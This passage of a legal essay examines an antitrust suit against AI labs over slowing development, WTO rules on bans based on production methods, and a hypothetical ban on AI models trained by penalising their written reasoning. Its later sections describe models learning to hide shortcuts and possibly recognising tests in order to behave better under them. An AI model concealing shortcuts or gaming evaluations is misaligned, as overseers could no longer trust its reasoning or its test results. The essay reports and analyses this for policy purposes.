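Less than a year later, on 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports their claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs say most of the coordination happened on 12 September, when Amodei published his first essay on pacing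 and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded in agreement. They also cite the July statement about competitive pressure.

The plaintiffs and the signatories of that statement both think competition makes developers move faster than they would under an agreement, but the plaintiffs consider that speed a benefit to customers and the signatories consider it a danger. The plaintiffs don't object in their suit to a company slowing down alone, but the signatories say competitive pressure prevents companies from doing that.

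To win, the plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and public statements on the same day may not be enough. If they do, the companies could find it hard to defend the agreement on safety grounds. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves and argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument. In November 2026 a judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the AI case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

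Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman said companies didn't need to wait for one before starting work. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption.

A law on training would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be following a government rule instead of agreeing on one among themselves. The plaintiffs say they do not object to the companies asking for regulation. But Huamani reports that President Trump has rejected calls for regulation and that his administration wants American laboratories to outpace Chinese ones. An American law would also leave developers in China free to continue, unless the two governments reached an agreement that each could verify.

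## Does trade law let a country refuse goods because of how they were made?

A government that can't regulate foreign producers can still refuse their products. But the members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which include all the large economies, have promised to limit such refusals. Since 1991, trade lawyers have argued over whether those promises let a country refuse goods because of how they were made, grown or caught, known in trade law as their process and production methods (PPMs). The WTO has a separate agreement on services, and lawyers disagree about whether that agreement or the one on goods would cover an AI model.

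Trade law often lets a country refuse goods because of how they were made, provided the country has an accepted aim and treats its suppliers even-handedly. In each of the four leading WTO disputes, the importing country lost at least in part but did not have to give up its basic policy.

### The promises and the exceptions

The WTO's main rules on goods are in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a treaty first agreed in 1947. Article I requires most-favoured-nation treatment, which means a country that gives an advantage to one country's coffee must give the same advantage to like coffee from every other member. Article III requires national treatment, so a country's internal laws must treat imported coffee no less favourably than like coffee grown at home. Article XI allows tariffs but forbids most bans and quotas on imports.

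A country may still enforce an internal law at its border. If it bans the sale of lead paint, customs officers can turn away foreign lead paint, and a tribunal would judge the ban under Article III, which requires only equal treatment. The first major dispute over PPMs was whether a law about fishing nets or factories also counts as a law about products.

Much depends on whether two products are "like". Tribunals judge how far the products compete by looking at their physical properties, uses, customs classification and consumers' tastes. Two tins of tuna can be identical even if only one catch killed dolphins. Some scholars wanted to treat such products as unlike because a legitimate policy distinguishes them, but Sifonios and Ziegler (2020), in *Tuna – Dolphin Forever*, report that the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals, has not endorsed this. Strong consumer feeling about dolphins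 could still matter, because it would make the two tins compete less.

Under the GATT, a rule breaches national treatment if it worsens the competitive position of imports compared with like domestic goods, whatever the rule's purpose. *Sealing the Deal*, a commentary from the American Society of International Law, calls this test extreme because innocent regulation could fail it, but adds that the rule itself must cause the harm to imports. A rule about how goods are made (a PPM rule) will often fail this test because countries make things differently. The government then has to rely on the general exceptions in Article XX.

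Under the first of Article XX's two steps, a measure must serve a listed aim and have the required link to it. A measure to protect public morals, or the life or health of humans, animals or plants, must be "necessary". Tribunals decide this by weighing how much the measure contributes to its aim against how much it restricts trade, and by checking whether a less trade-restrictive alternative would work as well. A measure to conserve exhaustible natural resources need only "relate to" that aim, but the country must also restrict its own producers or consumers.

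At the second step, the country must not apply the measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or that amounts to a disguised restriction on trade. This requirement comes from the opening text of Article XX, which lawyers call the chapeau.

One of the treaty's listed exceptions covers the products of prison labour. A shoe made in a prison may look like any other shoe, so the treaty evidently allows at least one import ban based purely on how a product was made.

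### Tuna: does the method affect the product?

In the eastern tropical Pacific, tuna often swim beneath dolphins. Fishing crews find the dolphins, encircle them with nets and haul in the tuna below, which can kill the dolphins. American law allowed the US fleet to kill or injure no more than 20,500 dolphins a year there. It also banned tuna from any country whose boats killed more than 1.25 times as many dolphins per cast of the net as American boats. The ban shut Mexican tuna out of the American market, and Mexico complained.

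The GATT panel report *United States – Restrictions on Imports of Tuna* (1991) rejected the American argument that the embargo merely enforced a domestic law at the border. The panel reasoned that rules about dolphins could not affect tuna as a product, so the embargo was an import ban that breached Article XI. Even under Article III, the United States would have had to treat Mexican tuna no worse than American tuna, regardless of how many dolphins Mexican boats killed.

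The panel also found that the exceptions did not justify refusing the goods, because it read them as protecting only life and resources within the importing country's own jurisdiction. It feared that a broader reading would let each country dictate policies to all the others, and that only countries with identical regulations could then count on trading with one another.

The panel also had a narrower objection, which would have defeated the embargo on its own. Mexico's limit on dolphin deaths depended on the American average, so Mexico could learn the limit only after its boats had fished. If American boats killed an average of four dolphins per cast, the Mexican limit would be five, but if they cut their average to two, it would fall to 2.5. The panel did not think such an unpredictable limit could be necessary to protect dolphins. It added that the United States had not tried hard enough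 to negotiate.

But the panel accepted a voluntary "dolphin safe" label. Companies could sell tuna with or without it, and any advantage the label gave came from shoppers' free choice.

The report never became binding, because GATT members could adopt one only by consensus and the United States did not agree. Sifonios and Ziegler write that many commentators nevertheless assumed for years that the GATT prohibited PPM measures. Other scholars criticised the panel for reading the treaty too literally.

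### Shrimp: a ban that failed and then survived

Nets that catch shrimp can also drown sea turtles. The United States required its trawlers to use turtle excluder devices, which let turtles escape, and banned shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting turtles. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO. A panel agreed with them, reasoning that making imports depend on the exporting country's policies could threaten the whole trading system.

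In October 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body rejected that reasoning. It said that many measures covered by the exceptions might make market access depend on the exporter's policies, and that ruling them all out in advance would make most of the exceptions useless.

The Appellate Body then applied the two steps. Turtles were an exhaustible resource, since living species can die out. The ban was closely linked to conserving them and exempted farmed shrimp and other shrimp whose harvest did not endanger turtles. American boats had matching duties. All the turtle species concerned were found in American waters, which gave the United States a "sufficient nexus" to them. The Appellate Body left open whether a country could protect animals that never came near it.

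The ban failed on the second step. American officials required foreign governments to adopt essentially the same programme as their own and ignored other ways of protecting turtles. The United States had also negotiated seriously with countries in the Caribbean and western Atlantic but not with the four complainants.

The United States kept its statute but changed how it applied the law. Officials would accept a foreign programme that was "comparable in effectiveness", and would admit shrimp caught with the devices even from an uncertified country. American diplomats also joined talks on protecting turtles in the Indian Ocean and South-East Asia. Malaysia complained again, arguing that the United States had to conclude an agreement before it could ban anything. In 2001 the WTO's Appellate Body answered that such a requirement would give every negotiating partner a veto. It allowed the revised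 ban as long as the United States continued to seek an agreement in good faith.

These rulings give a government good reason to judge foreign rules by their results. They also make a unilateral ban slower and more expensive to run, since officials have to study each exporter's system and keep negotiating.

### Seals: public morals

The EU banned most seal products because many Europeans thought seal hunts were cruel. It exempted products from hunts by Inuit and other indigenous communities, and from hunts meant to manage marine resources. Canada and Norway complained.

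In 2014 the Appellate Body accepted that the EU's ban on seal products was necessary to protect public morals. The public morals exception is particularly useful for PPM rules because people at home can object morally to buying the products of cruelty abroad. But the ban's exemption for indigenous hunts gave seal products from Greenland an advantage over Canadian and Norwegian ones, which breached most-favoured-nation treatment. According to the WTO's official summary, *EC – Seal Products* (2021), the EU could not justify this under the chapeau.

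Indigenous hunts can also be cruel, so exempting them was hard to explain as animal protection. In 2015 the EU kept its general ban on seal products but dropped the exception for managing marine resources and added an animal-welfare condition to the one for indigenous hunts.

A moral exception could easily become too broad, since people can object to almost anything. The chapeau limits this by requiring a government to apply its stated morals consistently, but it does little to restrict which morals the government can invoke.

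### Methods that leave no trace

Another WTO treaty, the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement), covers compulsory product rules, which it calls technical regulations. Its definition covers rules on "product characteristics or their related processes and production methods" (quoted in ABlawg, 2014, a University of Calgary law blog).

A rule that dairies must pasteurise milk easily fits the definition, because heating changes the milk. Lawyers disagree about whether the definition also covers methods that leave no trace in the finished product, which they call non-product-related PPMs. On a narrow reading, "their related" means that the method must relate to the product's characteristics, so a rule about protecting dolphins or turtles during fishing falls outside the agreement. On a broader reading, a method can relate to a product without physically changing it.

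The seal case left this question open. The Appellate Body said that a method needs a sufficient nexus to the product's characteristics to count as related, but it did not decide whether the EU's seal rules laid down such methods. Labels are easier to classify because the next sentence of the definition, as quoted in *What is a Technical Regulation in the TBT Agreement*, includes labelling requirements "as they apply to a product, process or production method", without the word "related".

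A rule that falls outside the TBT Agreement must still comply with the GATT, which applies different tests. The TBT Agreement forbids technical regulations that restrict trade more than a legitimate aim requires, and it has no separate list of exceptions. Instead, a tribunal considers the rule's purpose when deciding whether the rule discriminates. A rule may put imports at a disadvantage if the disadvantage stems exclusively from a legitimate regulatory distinction.

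Mexico tested this in 2008, when it challenged the American rules for the "dolphin safe" label. Tuna caught by encircling dolphins, the method most Mexican boats used, could not carry the label. In 2012 the Appellate Body found discrimination, mainly because the United States was stricter in the eastern Pacific than elsewhere. Tuna from other oceans could carry the label even if dolphins had died in the nets.

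The United States could therefore comply by tightening its rules for everyone else. Its first attempt failed in 2015, but it revised the rules again in 2016, and in December 2018 the Appellate Body accepted that they were "calibrated" to the risks that different fishing methods posed in different seas. Mexico had won several rulings over ten years, but tuna caught by its main fishing method still could not carry the label.

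The Appellate Body also showed little of the 1991 panel's concern about one country acting to protect animals abroad. It accepted as sufficient that the United States wanted to stop its own market from encouraging harmful fishing. Sifonios and Ziegler conclude that objections to a measure's reach abroad are unlikely to matter much in future cases. That may be too confident, because companies could still sell unlabelled Mexican tuna in the United States, and an outright ban would need a stronger justification.

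### Palm oil: harm on somebody else's land

Indonesia's complaint against the EU concerned a less direct harm. If farmers start growing a crop for fuel instead of food, someone else may clear a forest to grow the missing food. The European Commission (2024) argues that this indirect land-use change can make biofuels from food crops raise emissions instead of reducing them. The EU therefore limited, and planned to phase out, the use of high-risk biofuels to meet its renewable-energy targets, and it classified palm oil as high-risk.

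No test of the fuel could detect this harm, and inspecting the plantation might not either, because the clearing may happen on another farm. So the EU had to rely on statistics about how crops expand.

In January 2025 a WTO panel accepted the EU's general approach but faulted its implementation. Palm Oil Magazine's *WTO Supports Indonesia* (2025) reports that the EU breached the TBT Agreement's non-discrimination rule by not reviewing its data in time. According to a press report republished by the Malaysian Palm Oil Board, the panel also found shortcomings in the procedure for certifying low-risk fuel and ruled that French tax incentives discriminated against palm oil. Malaysia had won a similar ruling in March 2024. The UN's food agency summarises that ruling as finding the limits valid but their design and implementation arbitrary or unjustifiable (FAO, 2024).

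Both sides could claim to have won. Palm Oil Magazine announced that the WTO had supported Indonesia, while The Jakarta Post ran the headline *WTO favours EU over Indonesia on palm oil restrictions* (2025). The EU (2025) told other members that the panel had found the EU's legal framework compatible with WTO rules, provided the EU made certain changes.

The panel treated the EU's limits as a technical regulation by applying the TBT Agreement to them. This doesn't settle the dispute over production methods that leave no trace in the product, because the crop a fuel comes from is arguably a characteristic of the fuel. The ruling is more useful as a warning that governments relying on estimates instead of inspections may have to keep the estimates current and give producers a workable way to prove that they are exceptions.

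Neither side appealed, according to Indonesia at Melbourne, a University of Melbourne blog. An appeal would have left the case unresolved, because the Appellate Body has lacked the members to hear cases since December 2019. The United States has blocked appointments to it. A government that loses can therefore prevent a ruling from taking effect by appealing. Even a binding ruling doesn't strike down a national law. If the losing country refuses to change its law, the winner can ask permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs.

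### What governments do now

Lawyers still disagree about PPMs, but governments already restrict imports based on them. In *Mirror Measures or the Need to Align Import Requirements*, Dupré and Kpenou (2025) use "mirror measures" to mean EU laws that make imports meet essential European production standards. The EU banned hormone-treated beef long ago, but Dupré and Kpenou think a wider change began with its 2019 climate and environmental programme. The table shows some of the main current measures.

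| Measure | What the importer faces | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| US ban on goods made with forced labour | For goods from China's Xinjiang region, customs presumes forced labour unless the importer gives clear and convincing evidence against it | General ban since 1930; Xinjiang rule since June 2022 |
| EU ban on goods made with forced labour | Authorities investigate and must establish the violation | Applies from December 2027 |
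| EU deforestation rules | Proof that cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soya or wood did not come from land cleared after 2020, with the location of each plot | Postponed twice; a December 2025 amendment set the start at 30 December 2026 for larger companies and June 2027 for the smallest |
| EU carbon border charge | A charge on the emissions from making steel, cement, aluminium, fertiliser and some other goods | Covers imports since January 2026; certificate sales start in February 2027 |
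| EU limits on residues of two neonicotinoid insecticides | Food must contain almost no residue | Since March 2026 |

The insecticide rule is the easiest to enforce. It is meant to protect pollinators, including those abroad, but spraying may leave a residue that inspectors can detect in the food. For deforestation, officials can compare the declared plots with satellite images. A shirt usually shows no sign of forced labour, so the American law makes the importer prove that none was used. Importers without verified figures for the carbon charge can use default values set by the EU.

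Russia requested consultations over the EU's carbon charge in May 2025, the first stage of a WTO dispute. The EU's best defence is that its own manufacturers also pay for their emissions. That defence is weaker while the EU still gives some of them free permits, which it is phasing out by 2034. China objects to the American rule on Xinjiang, and Indonesia, Brazil and other exporters object to the deforestation rules.

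Political support for these measures is not secure within Europe either. Dupré and Kpenou, who want more such measures, count the first delay to the deforestation rules among several setbacks in the EU's environmental policy.

### Legitimate aim or coercion?

Supporters of PPM measures argue that a country's shoppers should not have to fund harm that its own law forbids. They also point to free riding. If one country protects a shared fishery and another does not, the second gets some of the benefit and sells cheaper fish. Dupré and Kpenou add that rules on imports help prevent pollution havens.

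Fair competition is a strong political argument for these measures but a weak legal one. Article XX has exceptions for morals, health and conservation, but none for protecting domestic firms from cheaper rivals with laxer rules. A government that emphasises its own producers' costs may even help a complainant argue that the measure is a disguised restriction on trade.

Opponents see trade measures based on how goods are made as a way for rich countries to impose their values on poor ones. Thailand told WTO members in November 1998 that it had brought the shrimp case less for economic reasons than to defend multilateralism against unilateral action, according to the trade bulletin SUNS (1998). The power to refuse goods is also very unequal, because exporters can ignore a ban by a small country but not one by the United States or the EU.

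Sifonios and Ziegler reply that general international law gives no country a right to trade, and that each country may set its own conditions for importing products. But WTO members have given up part of that freedom by treaty, so this argument works better against the claim of illegal interference than against the claim that a country has broken its WTO commitments.

The 1991 panel's fear that trade would shrink to countries with identical rules has not come true. Sifonios and Ziegler note that members have challenged relatively few PPM measures. That record is less reassuring now because rules on carbon or deforestation affect far more trade than tuna labels do.

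Sasmal (2024), in *New Approaches and Challenges Regarding Trade, Climate Action, and the WTO*, warns that complying with differing standards is especially burdensome for small companies. She proposes that countries imposing carbon charges recognise equivalent foreign carbon prices, use standard methods to calculate emissions and let exporters ask for a review of decisions. These proposals resemble the changes the United States had to make to keep its shrimp ban. She also proposes spending the revenue on helping the affected countries cut their emissions, which no WTO ruling has required.

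## Could a country bar AI models because they were trained under laxer rules?

No WTO tribunal has ruled on a law about training AI models. Suppose country A bans the sale of any model whose developer penalised it during training for what it wrote in its reasoning, because such a model may learn to take shortcuts without mentioning them. Country B permits the practice, and a developer there wants to sell a model trained this way in A. Both countries belong to the WTO, and B complains.

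The developer could keep the weights on its own servers in B and charge customers for access. It could sell them a copy of the weights to download, or build the model into a household robot and ship the robot. A's legal duties would differ in each case, even if the weights were identical.

### Goods, services and downloads

The GATT covers all goods automatically, so if A bans certain robots, it has to defend the ban even if it never made any promise about robots. Services come under the 1994 General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Its duties on market access and national treatment apply only to services that a country has listed in its schedule, a document attached to the treaty. A can therefore refuse a service it hasn't listed more freely than it can refuse a good.

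A robot is clearly a good, and access to a hosted model is most naturally classified as a service. Downloaded weights are harder to classify. They seem to fit what Sekine calls "e-products" in *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law*, products that, like music, can be delivered on a disc or over the internet. Weights shipped on a hard drive are a good, but WTO members have never agreed on whether the same file is a good or a service when a customer downloads it. The EU sides with those who would apply GATS.

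The EU's practice is mixed, though its AI Act treats AI systems mainly as products, and in 2021 the EU notified the draft to the WTO committee on technical rules for goods. The Korean trade official Ko (2026), in *EU AI Act가 WTO TBT 협정의 이행에 제기하는 법적 도전과 과제*, also cites a 1997 dispute over magazines in Canada, in which the Appellate Body accepted that the GATT, which covers goods, and the GATS, which covers services, can both apply to one measure. A rule covering a robot that sends difficult questions to a server in B would be an example.

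| Form of import | Probable classification | Duties that bind A automatically | Duties that depend on A's schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Service | Equal treatment of suppliers from different foreign countries | Market access, national treatment, limits on technical standards |
| Downloaded weights | Disputed | Those for services or those for goods | The same as for a hosted model, or none if the file is a good |
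| Model inside a robot | Good, though its online functions may be services | All the main GATT duties; the TBT Agreement if the ban counts as a technical regulation | None for the robot itself |

### What has country A promised?

No country's GATS schedule mentions AI, but Chander argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Trade* that this doesn't matter. GATS applies to any measure affecting trade in services, whatever technology delivers them. In a dispute over Chinese limits on foreign publications and entertainment, the WTO's Appellate Body held that a general term in a schedule can come to cover new ways of supplying a service.

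At least 77 countries have made commitments on data processing, although some are narrow. Access to a general-purpose chatbot plausibly counts as data processing, since the customer sends in text and gets text back. But a service belongs in only one category, and a specific category normally takes precedence over a general one. Chander gives the example of an app that assesses skin lesions. A tribunal would probably classify it as a health service, so a country that had made commitments on data processing but not on health would have no duty to admit it. A's duties could therefore depend on what product a company built around the model.

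Chander also thinks that a commitment on medical diagnosis should cover the data processing used in diagnosis. Otherwise a government could open its market to foreign diagnostic companies and then make them use domestic AI. If A's ban deprived a foreign diagnostic company of the model it relied on, that company's government could use the same argument against the ban.

If A has made no relevant commitment, B can still rely on the most-favoured-nation rule, which covers even services A hasn't listed, unless A reserved an exemption. The wording of A's ban therefore matters. Chander uses the trade lawyer Steve Charnovitz's distinction between rules about how something was produced and rules about the exporting government's policy. A's ban is the first kind. Refusing every model from B because B's law was lax would be the second, and it would exclude developers in B who had never penalised reasoning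 while admitting developers from other countries who had.

### Quotas, standards and "like" services

If A has made a full commitment on data processing, Article XVI of GATS forbids it to limit the number of suppliers. In a dispute over American laws against online gambling, the WTO treated a ban on a service as a quota of zero. Chander applies this reasoning to a ban on automated insurance decisions, and Sekine thinks the EU AI Act may also breach Article XVI where it keeps a service off the market.

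Country A could reply that it hasn't set a quota, since any number of companies may sell models if they train them properly. This is a fairly strong argument, because otherwise every safety standard would count as a quota of zero for the companies that fail it. A tribunal that agreed would probably judge the ban under Article VI instead, which covers domestic regulation.

Under Article VI, technical standards in committed sectors must not be more burdensome than necessary to ensure the quality of the service. Sekine cites a working definition from WTO negotiations that covers a service's characteristics and "the manner in which it is supplied". The AI Act's requirement that high-risk systems allow human oversight fits this definition quite well. A's rule fits less well, because B's developer finished the training before it supplied anything. B would also have to show that nobody could reasonably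 have expected such a standard when A made its commitments, which is easy if A made them in the 1990s.

A has a practical reason to prefer Article VI, because B would then have to prove that the standard was unnecessary. If A breaches Article XVI and relies on an exception, A has to prove that its ban is necessary. Who has the burden of proof may decide the case when there is little evidence either way.

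The national treatment rule for services, Article XVII, also applies, so B would compare its models with like ones from A's own companies. As with goods, likeness depends on how far the models compete. In the gambling dispute, the United States argued that online gambling was unlike casino gambling because software produced the results, but the tribunal never ruled on the point. Chander reports that there is still no case law on how the method of supply affects likeness. Here the two kinds of model would probably count as like. Customers use them for the same tasks and can't tell which developer penalised the reasoning, so the training can hardly affect their choice.

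The ban could still break trade rules even if its wording treated domestic and foreign models alike. Chander imagines a country whose own insurers rarely use AI, where a ban on automated decisions would mostly affect foreign insurers. A's rule would have a similar effect if most of B's developers had penalised reasoning and none of A's had. Chander also warns that governments can use size thresholds against foreign companies. If A applied its ban only above 10^26 operations and none of its own developers trained models that large, B would have a strong argument that A had chosen the threshold to protect its own developers.

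But rules about process are more familiar in services law than in goods law. Regulators often license accountants and engineers because their work is hard to judge directly, and Chander sees the same reason to ask how an AI system reaches its decisions. A's rule would therefore look less strange under GATS than a rule about fishing nets once did under the GATT. Still, A may be unable to check how a company in B trained its model, whereas a licensing board can check an engineer's qualifications.

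### Which exceptions could A use?

If A has made a full commitment, B could probably prove at least one breach, and A would then need an exception. Article XIV of GATS excuses measures necessary to protect public morals, public order, or life and health. It also covers measures necessary to enforce otherwise lawful rules on matters such as fraud, privacy and safety.

A would do best to rely on protecting life and health, or on public order, though the public order exception requires a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. Public morals would be a weaker ground. The Appellate Body accepted that the EU's seal ban was necessary to protect public morals, although the ban failed under the chapeau. But A would struggle to show that its people had strong moral feelings about a training technique, because most of them would never have heard of it.

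Sekine finds that the EU AI Act's aims mostly fit the Article XIV exceptions and concludes that a tribunal could find the Act consistent with WTO rules, with the necessity requirement as the biggest hurdle. *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (2024), published in the Journal of International Economic Law, is less reassuring and identifies potential conflict between the Act's bans on certain AI systems and both agreements. The two conclusions are compatible because a ban can breach the basic duties and still qualify for an exception.

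However, neither conclusion settles A's case, which is about whether a country may refuse one of two models that do the same job because its developer trained it differently. The AI Act prohibits systems because of what they do, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, and a regulator can usually see what a system does. Chander's examples concern whether a company used AI at all.

Article XIV *bis* has a separate exception for security, but it would rarely help. Its most relevant clause covers action taken during war or another emergency in international relations. In 2019 a panel interpreted that to mean situations such as armed conflict, heightened tension or general instability, but not ordinary political or economic differences. Sekine concludes that the clause wouldn't cover the EU AI Act in peacetime. Another panel has since read "emergency" somewhat more broadly. To satisfy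 the other rules, A would also have to apply the ban to friendly and hostile countries alike, which would weaken its security claim.

### Is the ban necessary?

Tribunals judge necessity under GATS as they do under the GATT, including by asking whether a less restrictive alternative exists. Keeping AI systems from concealing dangerous behaviour is clearly an important aim. But a ban is about as restrictive as a measure can be, so A needs good evidence that the ban works.

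Suppose ten foreign developers each offer a model in A, and six of them penalised the model's reasoning during training. If A relies on the developers' own declarations, perhaps two of the six will be honest and withdraw. If A demands an audited training record, it might keep out five of the six, while the sixth gets in by forging its records. But some innocent developers might refuse to open their records or might not have kept the right ones.

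| What A requires | Offending models kept out | Compliant models kept out |
|---|---|---|
| A signed declaration | 2 of 6 | 0 of 4 |
| An audited training record | 5 of 6 | 2 of 4 |

If A relies on declarations, the ban mostly penalizes developers who answer honestly, and B can argue that it contributes little to safety. Requiring audits would make the ban contribute much more, but B can argue that it excludes models A has no reason to fear. A would be wiser to require audits and accept reports from qualified auditors in B, so that fewer such models are excluded. Enforcement doesn't have to be perfect, since the Appellate Body has set no minimum level of contribution and has accepted qualitative evidence as well as numbers.

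The science is a harder problem for A. In its 2001 ruling on a French asbestos ban, the Appellate Body said that a government may act in good faith on a minority scientific opinion from qualified and respected sources. That helps A, but nobody seriously disputed that asbestos kills people. A's main evidence is one small Google training run in which the model mentioned fewer of its shortcuts after a penalty affected its reasoning. A would have to show that the result applies to large commercial models and that hidden shortcuts endanger life or public order.

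The WTO's agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health lets governments act provisionally when the science is insufficient, provided they seek better evidence and review the measure. The GATT, GATS and the TBT Agreement have no equivalent clause. Country A could still copy the idea by giving its ban an expiry date and funding experiments in the meantime, which would make its claim to be acting on safety grounds more credible.

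B would also point out that the ban doesn't match the danger very well, because A's law still lets developers score only final answers, which may also teach a model to hide shortcuts. A would need to explain why it prohibits one cause of concealment and allows another.

B's best alternative is a limit on behaviour. A could give each model tasks on which it can cheat, count how often it takes a shortcut without mentioning it, and refuse models above a set rate. Google's finding is based on much the same measurement, so the evidence A needs for its ban also suggests that A could test for the problem. This test wouldn't require A to know anything about how the model was trained.

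A has two reasonable answers. One is that some developers show customers only a summary of the model's written reasoning, which may leave out what the regulator needs to see. A could easily fix this by requiring access to the full reasoning during the test. The more serious problem is that a model may recognise the test and behave better than usual. A tribunal would want to know how often models that passed the test went on to hide shortcuts in real use, but nobody has good figures for that.

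B could suggest other measures. Chander points to Germany, which permits automated decisions in insurance but requires human review when the answer is unfavourable. A could similarly admit every model but require a person to check the model's work in hospitals or power stations. A label stating how the developer trained the model would restrict trade even less, but it wouldn't protect people harmed by somebody else's model, and it would be no easier for A to verify than compliance with the ban.

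On present evidence, a flat ban would probably fail the necessity test, mainly because country A could test how models behave instead. A would have a much better chance if its law admitted any model that passed either an audit of its training or a demanding test of its behaviour. It could also limit the rule to dangerous uses and review it as the science improved.

A also has to treat domestic and foreign developers consistently. The United States persuaded the Appellate Body that its gambling laws were necessary to protect public morals, but it couldn't show that its ban on remote betting also applied to American companies taking bets on horse races. If A let a national champion penalise reasoning, or checked foreign developers much more strictly than its own, it could lose in the same way.

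### A model inside a robot

For the robot, much depends on whether the ban is a technical regulation under the TBT Agreement. It qualifies if penalising the model's reasoning during training counts as a production method related to the robot's characteristics. Catching tuna in nets that also trap dolphins doesn't change the tuna, but every training step changes a model's weights, so A can argue that the method is more like pasteurising milk. B would answer that a laboratory can test whether milk has been heated, while no known test can show whether a developer scored a model's reasoning.

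A has the better argument if the effect on the model is real. Under the agreement's definition, the method must relate to the product's characteristics, but an inspector need not be able to infer the method from them. The Malaysian palm oil ruling may also help A, because the panel accepted that eligibility to count as renewable energy is a characteristic of a biofuel. A could argue by the same reasoning that being overseeable is a characteristic of a robot.

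Under the TBT Agreement, B would have to prove that the ban restricts trade more than necessary. If that agreement doesn't apply and the ban breaches the GATT, A would have to prove that one of the GATT's exceptions justifies it. But the TBT Agreement requires governments to base rules on a product's performance rather than its design wherever appropriate. Clearer evidence from A that the training method changes the robot's behaviour would therefore make it easier for B to argue that A should regulate the behaviour instead.

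The agreement also requires that A's compliance checks be no stricter than necessary to give A "adequate confidence" that the robots obey the rule. Ko explains that tribunals allow stricter checks where a failure would be more dangerous, so a medical device may need closer inspection than a toy. If a supplier's own declaration would give the same confidence as an inspection, A should accept it. A declaration about training methods usually wouldn't, because it may be the only evidence of how the training was done.

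A must also give B's producers the same access to its approval process as it gives its own producers in a comparable situation. According to Ko, the Appellate Body has said that whether situations are comparable depends partly on whether the regulator can confirm that the product complies. If A could read its own developers' training records but B prevented its companies from sharing theirs, A could argue that the situations were not comparable. That may be A's best answer to a complaint about unequal inspections, but it would fail if A had refused a workable way to inspect in B.

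Ko's main conclusion is that the TBT Agreement assumes a fixed product that inspectors can examine once, whereas an AI system may keep changing after approval. If A demanded a full audit after every minor update, it could easily be asking for more than adequate confidence requires. If A ignored updates, a developer could get a model approved and then start penalising its reasoning.

Ko also doubts some of the AI Act's rules on training data. Developers may be unable to check a huge dataset for errors, and China told other WTO members in 2022 that the draft Act's demand for complete and error-free data was unrealistic. The final Act softened that demand. These arguments are about data quality and inspecting the finished system, so they don't establish whether a government may ban a training technique, though A's rule is at least easier to obey than a demand for perfect data.

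### Access to the developer's code

To check whether a model violates its ban, A would need to see samples of the rewards the model received and the code that calculated them. Many digital trade agreements restrict demands for such access. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada that took effect in 2020 forbids each country to require access to a program's source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of importing or selling that program. It still lets a regulator demand the code for a specific investigation, inspection or enforcement action, with safeguards against leaks.

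If A and B had signed a similar clause, A could argue that it doesn't apply, because it protects the source code of "that software", and the reward code helped to make the model but isn't part of the product on sale. Weights aren't source code in the ordinary sense either. B could reply that this reading would defeat the clause's purpose of protecting trade secrets. A could avoid some of this dispute by auditing developers individually, in specific inspections, instead of requiring all of them to submit code before a sale.

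The TBT Agreement also requires regulators to protect confidential business information. The AI Act lets official assessors examine a trained model and its parameters in some cases, and Ko sees a possible conflict with that requirement, especially since examining the parameters may not show why the model made a decision. That objection is weaker against A, because reward code is ordinary software and a competent programmer can see whether it scores the written reasoning.

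In 2022 China asked the EU to drop regulators' access to source code from the draft AI Act, and the EU answered that officials would have to make a reasoned request for it. In May 2026 the European Parliament's *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy* called for digital trade agreements to preserve the technical access that regulators need to enforce the Act. It also called for civil society and independent researchers to have access to source code and algorithms. The resolution doesn't bind EU negotiators, but it identifies a real risk that a country could keep the right to regulate training but sign away the access it needs to check compliance.

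### Duties, appeals and retaliation

In 1998, WTO members agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as software downloads. That moratorium lapsed on 30 March 2026, after ministers meeting in Cameroon failed to agree to extend it, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). It was still not in force on 6 October, when the WTO's General Council ended a meeting without a decision, as McLoone (2026) reports in *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

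The lapse doesn't make A's ban any more lawful, because the moratorium covered duties, not bans. It might let A tax downloads of models trained in ways A dislikes, but A would still have to identify those models and comply with the rules against discrimination. A tax would also be an odd response to a safety risk, since paying it wouldn't make the model less dangerous.

A may have given up that option anyway. Sixty-seven WTO members have negotiated an Agreement on Electronic Commerce that permanently bans such duties among participants. Other members have blocked its addition to the WTO's rules, and the United States says that it is not a WTO agreement, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). The agreement has no source-code clause because negotiators set that subject aside after the United States withdrew its support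 for such provisions.

Even if B won, A might not have to comply. A could block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which still can't hear cases. According to the Mail & Guardian, the WTO's director of legal affairs counts 25 of these "appeals into the void", four in the past year, but adds that many countries choose not to appeal. The EU, China and dozens of other members have promised to use arbitration for appeals among themselves. If A and B both belonged to that group, A would find it harder to block the ruling.

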